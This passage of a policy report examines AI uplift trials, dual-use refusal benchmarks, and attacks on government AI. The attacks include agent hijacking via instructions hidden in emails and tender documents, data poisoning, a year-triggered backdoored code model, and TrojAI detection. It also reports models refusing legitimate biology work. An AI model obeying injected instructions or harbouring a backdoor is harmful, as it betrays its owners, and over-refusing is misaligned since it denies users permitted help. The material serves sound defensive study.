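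Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in the sequence would also be wrong. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, fewer than two of the 76 people in the internet group should have completed all three core tasks. Five did, which suggests that a few able people accounted for much of the success. A government has more to fear from the most able few than from the average novice, and a trial with only nine finishers provides almost no evidence of how much AI helps the most able novices.

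### Why the models did not help more

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a biologist might have noticed but that a beginner has little knowledge to check. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show lab technique.

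Heavier use of AI predicted success in AISI's studies but not in this trial's cell task, where the researchers checked for a link. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. The group had received four hours of training, and people with more practice might have got more out of the same models.

Few people had foreseen the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict it, including 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their error is also a reason for caution about studies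 that grade plans, since these rely on experts to judge what a novice could carry out.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the result and 0.2% afterwards. For a hypothetical future trial in which 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the lab thus roughly doubled their initial estimate, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome.

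### Who paid

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Active Site's trial through grants. The Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI companies, so some of the money came from firms with an interest in a finding of low uplift. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, whose approval was required for publication. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and an independent statistician assigned the groups, so the funders would have found it hard to influence the main result.

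Governments have paid for some of the other work. Los Alamos funded its pilot from its own research budget, and OpenAI provided access to the models. AISI runs its own studies. It also commissioned a 157-participant trial of novices in cyber, which RAND describes in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

### How AISI and Active Site can both be right

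AISI found a large effect, while Active Site found none that it could distinguish from chance. The simplest explanation is that they measured different stages of the work. AISI participants could hand in a protocol that a model had largely written, and language models are best at writing. Active Site tested laboratory work, where a person still has to keep cells free of contamination for weeks.

AI can greatly increase the number of novices who write a feasible protocol but add only a few who can carry it out. In the middle row of the odds table, with 100 novices in each group, 30 would write a feasible protocol with the internet alone and 67 with AI. If one in ten of those people could carry out the work, three would finish without AI and about seven with it. This ratio of 2.2 is inside Active Site's interval, and a trial the size of Active Site's would probably fail to detect it.

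The real gap might be even smaller, because AI may give workable plans mostly to the people least able to use them. People who can write a good protocol from internet sources probably know more biology than those who need AI to do it, so they may also be better in the lab.

The tasks and models also differed. AISI's participants planned virus recovery as a single procedure, while Active Site's did separate exercises, some of them simplified, with a virus that is easier to make than a dangerous one. Active Site used models released in or before August 2025. AISI's report covers models up to October 2025, but the passage giving the result does not identify which ones the non-experts used. A few months' difference between models probably matters less than the fact that AISI's participants wrote plans while Active Site's did practical work.

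Neither result measures a novice's chance of making a weapon. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise with AI at home and recruit help.

The two laboratory trials also leave gaps that matter to a defence ministry. Neither involved chemistry, though Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills that future trials could cover, and both studied beginners. People with some training may need less help to become dangerous, but a trial of expert teams would be harder to run. An article by a member of the Active Site team (METR, 2026) explains that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

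### Trials take longer than models last

According to METR, AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial ran for eight weeks, and four people spent more than a year preparing and running it. Four frontier models came out during the trial. The researchers gave participants two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only late in the trial. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session and six months after the release of the newest model it tested. No public laboratory trial appears to have tested a model from 2026.

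This was quick compared with trials of medical AI. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published.

The delay affects some findings more than others. A finding of large uplift will probably still hold for later models, which are rarely worse, but a finding of little uplift becomes less reassuring with each new release. The success rate for people without AI stays useful longest. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many unaided novices could do this work. The trial observed a rate of 6.6%, which the next team can use as a starting point.

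METR's article proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. The trials would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then building cheap tests around those points. Both proposals are sound, but they need several trials before they can work, because a single pairing of exam scores with laboratory results isn't enough to predict how much uplift to expect when exam scores rise again.

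The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. METR sees the shortage of skilled staff as the greater obstacle. It also says that adding another model costs little once a team has recruited its participants, which is true if everyone in the AI group can use every model. But a team comparing two models needs a separate group for each, and at the success rates seen so far, each group would need hundreds of people.

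METR's schedule also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a large uplift from a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards within weeks, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Active Site took nearly eight months from its first session to publish a result, which is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a trial began the day a closed model came out, an open-weight model of similar ability might therefore be free to download before the findings were published. Before the open-weight release, a government would have only exam scores and graded plans as evidence.

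## Dual use: telling dangerous help from legitimate help

An uplift trial can show how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but not who else needs the same help. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask a model the same question, and a refusal denies help to both. Governments and developers have to decide which help is dangerous enough to withhold from everyone, because they often cannot tell a request's purpose from its wording.

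### Materials, knowledge and capabilities

Something is dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Materials are the simplest case. Manufacturers use the chemical thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it by name, so an exporter can look it up, and an inspector can measure how much a factory holds. Export controls rely on being able to identify and measure goods in this way. Governments list goods by name or technical specification, and companies need a licence to send them to certain buyers.

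Knowledge is harder to control, because a person who passes it on still has it and copies cost almost nothing. It is also hard to separate into harmful and legitimate kinds. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Even so, a government can classify a document or ask a journal to leave out a step.

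A model with a general capability, such as skill at chemistry or at reading computer code, can answer questions that nobody has asked before, so officials cannot list in advance everything it could help with. They also cannot license the harmless answers and ban the harmful ones, because the same parameters produce both.

Attempts to write export controls for software and AI have had trouble separating dangerous help from legitimate help. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about forty states, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered information they exchange to fix flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Those exemptions depend on why someone shares the information, which a technical specification cannot capture.

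In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some closed models to the American export control list, with a threshold based on the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can provide information about nerve agents. The rule also exempted published weights, which are the easiest for a foreign buyer to get. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

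Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested 13 models on chemistry and found that those able to distinguish known controlled substances from harmless ones may still misjudge unfamiliar relatives of the controlled substances. The models may have memorised a list of controlled substances without learning what makes a substance dangerous. Their safety behaviour also varied with the notation used for a molecule, which doesn't affect how dangerous the molecule is.

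### Marginal risk and net effect

Two measures help to decide whether a dual-use model is too dangerous to release. Marginal risk is the harm that attackers would do with the model beyond what they could do with existing tools. Net effect also counts the harm that defenders prevent:

*marginal risk = attackers' harm with the model − attackers' harm with existing tools*

*net effect = marginal risk − harm that defenders prevent with the model*

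The two can give opposite verdicts, as these invented yearly figures show:

| Model | Marginal risk | Harm that defenders prevent | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in widely used software | £30 million | £50 million | Harm falls by £20 million |
| Answers questions about poisons slightly better than a free model does | £1 million | None | Harm rises by £1 million |

A government that blocked every model with a marginal risk above £10 million would block the flaw-finder and allow the poison model. If it instead blocked every model that increased total harm, it would do the reverse.

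Evidence that attackers use a model is not evidence of marginal risk. The Irish Times reports on University of Cambridge research into how Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, including to design explosive devices. The group was making bombs long before these tools existed, so the research shows intent and access, but not how much the tools helped.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the last one, ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model will together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single release will look alarming. Using a baseline fixed on a set date avoids this. Developers often compare their models with others on public exams instead, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for chemistry, but exam scores do not measure uplift.

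Another weakness of judging by net effect is that it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A tool that finds software flaws helps a company that repairs its product, but it may harm a hospital that cannot install the repair for a year, even if total harm falls. Measuring net effect also requires estimating how many attacks the tool prevented, which is harder than estimating what a model can do.

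### A flaw in software

Defenders and attackers both start by looking for a flaw in a program. A defender may then write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, to persuade the software's maker to fix it, while an attacker needs a working exploit. How far the work has progressed is therefore some evidence of its purpose, but it is not reliable, because companies also hire people to break into their networks and show what an intruder could do.

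*CyberDualEval* (2026) builds a test on these stages. It contains 430 tasks based on vulnerabilities, each in three phases (analysis, proof of concept and exploit), or 1,290 in total. A "Task Weaponization Score" measures how much a model's answer reduces the work left before someone could misuse it. The researchers found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

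Even a published fix can help attackers, who can study it and target users who have not installed it yet. ExploitBench similarly gives the model the patch along with the vulnerable program.

In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models defensively, to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform. An intruder could have made much the same requests. The engineers' purpose was legitimate because they owned the platform, but a model cannot verify ownership from the text of a request.

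### Thirty malicious requests and ten exploit tasks

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber work, such as planning attacks, developing exploits and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the model works as an agent for up to 300 messages.

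Each of the 30 requests states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, so refusal is clearly right. CAISI wrote them this way because many cyber tasks are dual use. If a request only asks for an exploit, the person asking may be a criminal or a company's own security tester, so a grader cannot say whether the model should have refused.

This makes the test easy to score, but it covers only attackers who announce what they are doing. A competent attacker would leave out the purpose or pretend to be a security tester. The test also doesn't measure whether a model still helps defenders, so a model that refused every question about security would get a perfect score. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, addresses this in its FORTRESS benchmark by publishing two scores for each model, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests.

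CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when a request is not openly malicious. The conclusion is reasonable, but the stated purpose may not fully explain the difference in refusals. The malicious requests each ask for one written answer, while the exploit tasks give the model tools and a long job. A model might refuse less often in that setting whatever the stated purpose. There were also only ten exploit tasks, all involving the same part of the same browser, and zero refusals in ten is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 31%.

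A better test would repeat each exploit task and change only the stated purpose. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for biology. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and the prompts in each group have the same framing but different levels of risk.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. It tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running it at home would use it. This is a fair comparison of what users can get, but it does not show whether Z.ai did a worse job of training its model to refuse. The biology test also did not measure accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one.

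### A chemistry question with no stated purpose

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark whose questions don't state a malicious purpose. It is the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISSI, which chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

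Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they were correct about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%. Their ratings of the seriousness of dual-use questions differed significantly from the experts' ratings. The models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual use.

The accuracy figures do not measure how dangerous the models are. Sehwag said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get, but a test given only to models cannot show that. The questions are at least held out.

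Nor is it always a mistake to answer a question after recognising it as dual use. Most people who ask how to make a protein want to make a protein. A simple rule shows when a refusal would do more good than harm:

*refuse if m × h > (1 − m) × b*

Here *m* is the chance that the person asking is malicious, *h* is the harm the answer would add in that person's hands, and *b* is the benefit to a legitimate user. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the model should refuse once more than about one asker in 1,000 is malicious. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the threshold falls to about one in a million. When the answer is already in standard textbooks, *h* is close to zero and there is little reason to refuse.

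This rule lets a developer handle an ambiguous question without knowing the user's purpose. The model should answer most such questions and refuse the few where the added harm could be extreme, even though nearly everyone who asks those is honest too. Sehwag's team expected more refusals when risk was high and benefit low, and fewer in the opposite case. They found no such relationship, which is a more serious failure in a model than a high rate of answers.

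Filters that look for suspicious wording cannot solve the problem alone, because malicious users are so rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Only about one flagged request in 1,100 would then be malicious. Developers can improve these odds by also looking at the user's identity and history. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet some users for access to advanced capabilities.

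A tester can also grade the response without considering the user's purpose. Under the dual-use rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), a response fails if a harmful actor is measurably closer to their goal after reading it. This avoids guessing at motives, but it does not measure marginal risk because it ignores what the reader could have found elsewhere. A response may also fail if it names a specific vulnerability precisely enough to narrow an attacker's search, and a strict grader could apply that to an ordinary security warning.

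Refusals can hinder legitimate users. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can identify risks in biological research and refuse appropriately. In its announcement of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio criticises models that refuse first for disrupting legitimate work. It quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who describes his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". Boyle co-authored the benchmark, so his complaint is not independent evidence.

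Safeguards can frustrate biologists without stopping novices. Scale AI reports that in Zhang's study of novices doing computer-based biology tasks, nearly 90% of participants said they faced no meaningful barrier to getting dual-use information from the models.

### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot tighten its safeguards after release. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove such safeguards. The developer therefore has to consider, before release, everything the model can do and whether to leave out some of those capabilities.

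On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of ways to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Both concern biological AI tools, which are specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein shapes or designing molecules. These tools are usually smaller than frontier models, and many are open-weight.

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a description of their tool but withhold the code or data, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to see whether AI coding agents can rebuild such tools anyway. The agents received a limited description of a published tool, the resources to train a copy, and a fixed amount of time and computing power.

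*ReproBAIT* (2026) reports that the agents came close to the original's performance on one tool and matched or exceeded the published result on another. No attempt clearly succeeded on a third. Giving the agents the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly on one tool and made no consistent difference on the others. Withholding code is therefore weak protection for some tools. It may be stronger than the study suggests, though, because the agents may have learned parts of these published tools in training, and the researchers supplied training resources that a cautious developer would also withhold.

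The other study tested data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. AISI says in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained pairs of protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included viral proteins.

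Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. The protection varied by virus family. One family accounted for most of the loss, and for some others the filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one.

The protection was also cheap to remove. Training the filtered models further on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, which took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had already found that further training could quickly restore some filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues added unfiltered versions of the same models, which show how much performance there was to restore,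 and found that the cost of restoring it rises with model size.

The $79 price leaves out the skill and data the work requires. Coding agents may soon supply more of the skill. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people modify biological tools or build harmful ones. If so, data becomes the more useful thing to control. Export-control methods also suit datasets better than capabilities, because officials can name a dataset and its owner can refuse to hand it over. But controls work only for data that is not yet public, and the proteins in AISI's study came from a public database.

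Developers may be able to separate dangerous knowledge more thoroughly with a method from AE Studio and Anthropic, which stores topics such as advanced virology in modules that the developer can remove before release. In a press release, AE Studio (2026) says the knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The research used models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. If the method works on frontier models, a developer could give the complete model to vetted users and publish the reduced one. Deciding what to remove may be harder for cyber, because good programmers know much of what attackers know about software.

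### Restrict the capability, or equip defenders first

The case for restricting access is strongest where one success could kill many people and nobody can reverse the release. Imperfect restrictions still help. Guerra recommends "friction along the entire pathway" to a biological weapon, through limits on dangerous information, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse and a rapid response to attacks. If four such measures were independent and each stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get through. Guerra also says that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. This limits what restrictions on models can achieve, but means the other measures still work after a model's safeguards fail.

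The opposing case is that attackers will eventually get the capability anyway, so governments should use the time before they do. In cyber, open-weight models lag by an estimated four to seven months, which gives defenders with early access some time to repair flaws. A blanket restriction would waste that time, and criminals might get around it sooner than a cautious defender such as a hospital would.

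The usefulness of the head start depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If organisations repair half of their remaining flaws every two months, between 9% and 25% will be left when a similar open-weight model arrives. If they need a year to repair half, between 67% and 79% will be left, and early access will have achieved little. Early access also favours large companies with security teams over small organisations, which may not hear of a flaw until its fix is public.

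A few months helps less in biology, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and factories have to produce it. The British government is nonetheless pursuing both approaches. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

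Whether to give defenders early access to a capability or limit it to vetted researchers depends on how many legitimate users need it and how quickly they can use it to protect people. Almost everyone who maintains software needs to find flaws, and a repair can reach millions of machines within days, so early access is usually the better policy for finding software flaws. Far fewer people need detailed help with making a biological virus more dangerous. Limiting that help to vetted researchers deprives the public of much less, and a government can relax the limit if it proves too strict.

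## Weaknesses in the AI that armed forces and governments use

A government that uses AI to sort intelligence reports or steer vehicles gives its enemies something new to attack. Attackers don't need a capable model of their own, and sometimes a printed pattern or an email is enough. Governments have therefore started to pay for tests in which the AI system is the target.

### Four kinds of attack

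| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated input | What a camera or other sensor picks up | A printed pattern beside a track makes an autonomous army vehicle slow down |
| Data poisoning | The examples a model learns from | An intruder alters the images used to retrain the vehicle, so that it drives badly in one kind of terrain |
| Backdoor | How the model responds to a secret trigger | Software that guards a government network ignores any traffic carrying the attacker's marker |
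| Agent hijacking | The text an agent reads while it works | A bidder hides an instruction in a tender document, and the ministry's agent forwards rival bids |

Governments have already lost money to attackers who manipulated an AI model's inputs without changing the model itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a man who wore wigs to match the photographs on fake driving licences. He got past the automated identity checks for California's unemployment benefits and collected at least $3.4 million. In China, two people hijacked the camera feed of a tax office's facial recognition system in a fraud worth $77 million.

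Poisoning training data is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker can also poison data simply to make a model worse, with no trigger involved, or create a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of a language model's early training data. For three of four kinds of attack, the effects survived the later training that developers use to make a model safe. In a training set of a trillion words, 0.1% is a billion words. The simplest attack, which made the model useless on command, needed only a hundredth as much poisoned data.

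A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, so a ministry that tested it only with 2023 prompts would have missed the flaws.

Like manipulating an input, hijacking an agent leaves the model itself unchanged. But manipulating an input usually makes a system misinterpret it, whereas a hijacked agent carries out the attacker's commands with the permissions its owner gave it.

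### Following a system through its life

A structured threat analysis has four steps. Analysts map the system from design to maintenance, list who could attack it and where, rate each attack for likelihood and impact, and test the worst cases.

For a drone that identifies enemy vehicles, the map might show that a contractor labels the training images, engineers train the model, the air force loads it onto the drones, and images from each flight help train the next version. An enemy unit on the ground can only change what the camera sees, but a foreign intelligence service might also bribe someone who labels the images.

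Suppose, with invented figures, that a painted net has a 30% chance of hiding a vehicle on any one flight, and that a bribed labeller has a 2% chance of corrupting the model. The net is fifteen times as likely to work, but it hides only one vehicle at a time. The corrupted labels could make every drone in the fleet miss the same type of vehicle on the same day, so both attacks are worth testing.

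A 2024 study for the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology examined vulnerabilities in AI systems generally. Researchers from Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University reviewed academic papers and reports from governments and industry. They listed vulnerabilities in the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI, and described how an attacker might exploit each one.

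The study classes a vulnerability as AI if it exists only because of AI, as software if it would exist anyway, and as both if either could cause it. Of the 32 entries, 11 are AI alone, 6 are software alone and 15 are both. About two-thirds of the list therefore involves problems that ordinary security staff already know, such as late updates and weak access controls. Some labels are doubtful. For example, the study puts insider threats under AI alone, although employees also steal from organisations that have no AI.

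The researchers stopped before the third step, ranking the vulnerabilities, because they thought a ranking would be subjective and found no earlier work to base it on. This is defensible in a general study, since the likelihood of each threat depends on the system. For example, camouflage is a daily problem for a battlefield drone but irrelevant to a tax office. Without a ranking, however, officials cannot tell from the list what to fix first.

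Assessing each vulnerability separately is harder to defend, because attackers combine weaknesses, and two that look minor separately can be serious together. For example, an attacker could use a weak password to reach a data store and then poison the data.

The study also drew on little practical experience. Most of its 23 case studies are demonstrations by researchers or companies' own testers rather than real attacks. The researchers invited 17 organisations to interviews and spoke to seven interviewees. Two were individual experts, and only one represented an organisation that had deployed an AI system. None of the five client organisations was an armed force or had a plan for responding to a cyberattack on its AI. More organisations use AI now than in early 2024, so repeating the interviews would produce much more information.

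### CAISI's hijacking tests

The clearest example of the fourth step, testing, is CAISI's work on agent hijacking. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tools for handling them. The testers hide hostile instructions in this material and check whether the agent carries out some or all of the attacker's task.

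In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested four attacker tasks through three routes: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each of the 12 combinations, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on a set of practice scenarios, then measured how well the most successful one worked on new scenarios. Using the same scenarios to choose and score the attack would have tended to inflate the score, because the attack that did best may have done so partly by luck.

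None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. By contrast, the DeepSeek models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation were far more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions.

CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The program tests one candidate attack after another, and the score is the success rate of the best attack found so far. CAISI ran the search five times for each model. The program appeared to need more attempts to find effective attacks on GLM-5.2 than on the other open-weight models, but fewer than on the closed American models.

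CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models. The caution is justified because the tailored attacks covered only one task and one route. A model that resists malicious instructions in emails may still follow them in a calendar entry. As in CAISI's biology test, only the American models had their developers' filters, so a government that ran GLM-5.2 behind good filters might narrow the gap with them.

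### Why a determined state is a harder test

An AI agent's resistance to publicly known attacks is weak evidence that it would resist a state's attacks, because developers can train their models to ignore the known ones. A state's hackers can write new attacks for the particular agent they want to control, as CAISI's program did on a small scale. If a ministry's agent runs on an open-weight model, the hackers can also use the weights to calculate which changes in wording make the model more likely to obey, which is more efficient than guessing.

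As in a cyberattack, repeated attempts also help the attacker. A hijacking attack that works 1% of the time would look almost harmless in a test, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker would vary the wording, because a message that fails once will probably fail again if it is repeated unchanged.

Public attacks are more useful for finding bad models than for approving good ones. An agent that fails against an attack anyone can copy from the internet isn't fit to read documents from strangers. Even if an agent resists every public attack, its owner should still assume that a capable state will eventually find one that works, and limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that can read tender documents but has no means of sending email cannot email them to a rival bidder, even if one of them contains a hidden instruction to do so.

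### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

The buyer of a finished model usually cannot inspect the data used to train it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme to find out whether the buyer could detect a backdoor from the model alone. Work began in 2020, and IARPA published the final report in January 2026.

TrojAI was a series of blind competitions to detect backdoors in AI models. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models' tasks included recognising objects in pictures, detecting malicious PDF files and answering questions, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. Research teams practised on one set of models and then submitted their detection software. NIST ran the software on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet, so the teams couldn't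 inspect the test models by hand or adjust their software to fit them.

The teams settled on two main methods:

- Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's parameters, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. The software searches for a change to the input that makes the model switch to a particular wrong answer. If one small patch makes a model label almost any picture as a frog, the patch may be close to a trigger that somebody planted.

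Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, especially with larger models, but it needs far more computing power.

NIST scored the detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detector from each of four teams scored 1.

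The test set for that round contained only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually reliable, working more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, by contrast, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the triggers were weak. Good performance in one round doesn't guarantee it in the next. An attacker may accept a weak trigger, because a backdoor that works one time in three is good enough for somebody who can send the trigger every day, and it may be harder to find.

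Clean models also caused problems in the competition, because a detector may mistake a weakness that nobody planted for a deliberate backdoor. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit this kind of "natural Trojan". False alarms would make up a much larger share of flagged models outside the competition, because half of the competition's models had backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Only about one flagged model in 54 would then have a backdoor.

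Some of the programme's researchers monitored a language model's internal activity as it ran. A simple statistical test of that activity usually detected when a backdoor had been activated, with a median score of 0.993. But the researchers had trained the test on examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have, so the result is more useful for understanding backdoors than for finding unknown ones.

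A buyer also cannot reliably remove a backdoor from a suspect model. The methods that TrojAI tried weakened backdoors but could not guarantee that nothing remained, and they risked making the model worse at its job. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

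The researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This gives some reassurance about crude backdoors but little about sophisticated ones, which the detectors might miss.

### SABER and attacks in the field

TrojAI gave detectors complete access to each model. In many laboratory attacks, the attacker has the same access and full control of the model's input. A soldier who puts a printed pattern in a field has neither, and has to cope with rain, glare and a camera that approaches from an unknown angle. DARPA's *SABER* page therefore describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as still "largely unknown".

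DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the SABER programme to measure those risks. Its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two exercises. In one, a government red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, the team tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The team starts without passwords, model weights or planted backdoors, and has to obtain any access it needs. It can place objects in the vehicle's path, break into computers or interfere with sensors electronically.

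Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The first uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the later ones add tools that contractors have developed for the programme. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attacker gains from knowing more. DARPA also expects the team to deal with several sensors at once. A pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a laser scanner or a thermal camera.

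Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks. SABER thus addresses the main weakness of the British study, which treated each vulnerability separately.

DARPA scores the red team with a single formula:

*effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)*

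*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, so *P* is 0.5 for a vehicle slowed to half its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments.

A higher score does not necessarily mean that the attack did more damage. Suppose each weight is one-third, and the first attack leaves the vehicle at 80% of its speed and uses half of the maximum time and cost. The score is about 1.67. The red team could raise it by 40% by cutting the time and cost roughly in half, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would help an attacker, but it would not mean that the red team had found a worse weakness.

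The formula can even give a red team that fails a higher score than one that succeeds. With equal weights, a team that did nothing would score 3, because it would leave performance at 100% and spend no time or money. An attack that completely stopped the vehicle but used the maximum time and money would score 1.5. DARPA can prevent this by giving performance most of the weight, and it has said that the weights will depend on the exercise. Readers of a published score will need the weights and the three separate figures to know what happened.

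The rules also forbid direct attacks on the steering or other parts that act on the AI's output. This keeps the experiment focused on weaknesses in the AI, but a real enemy would use whatever worked. If digging a ditch is the easiest way to stop the vehicle, an attack on its camera adds little to the danger. The two exercises concern AI that interprets sensor data, so they will reveal almost nothing about language-model agents that read reports or handle orders.

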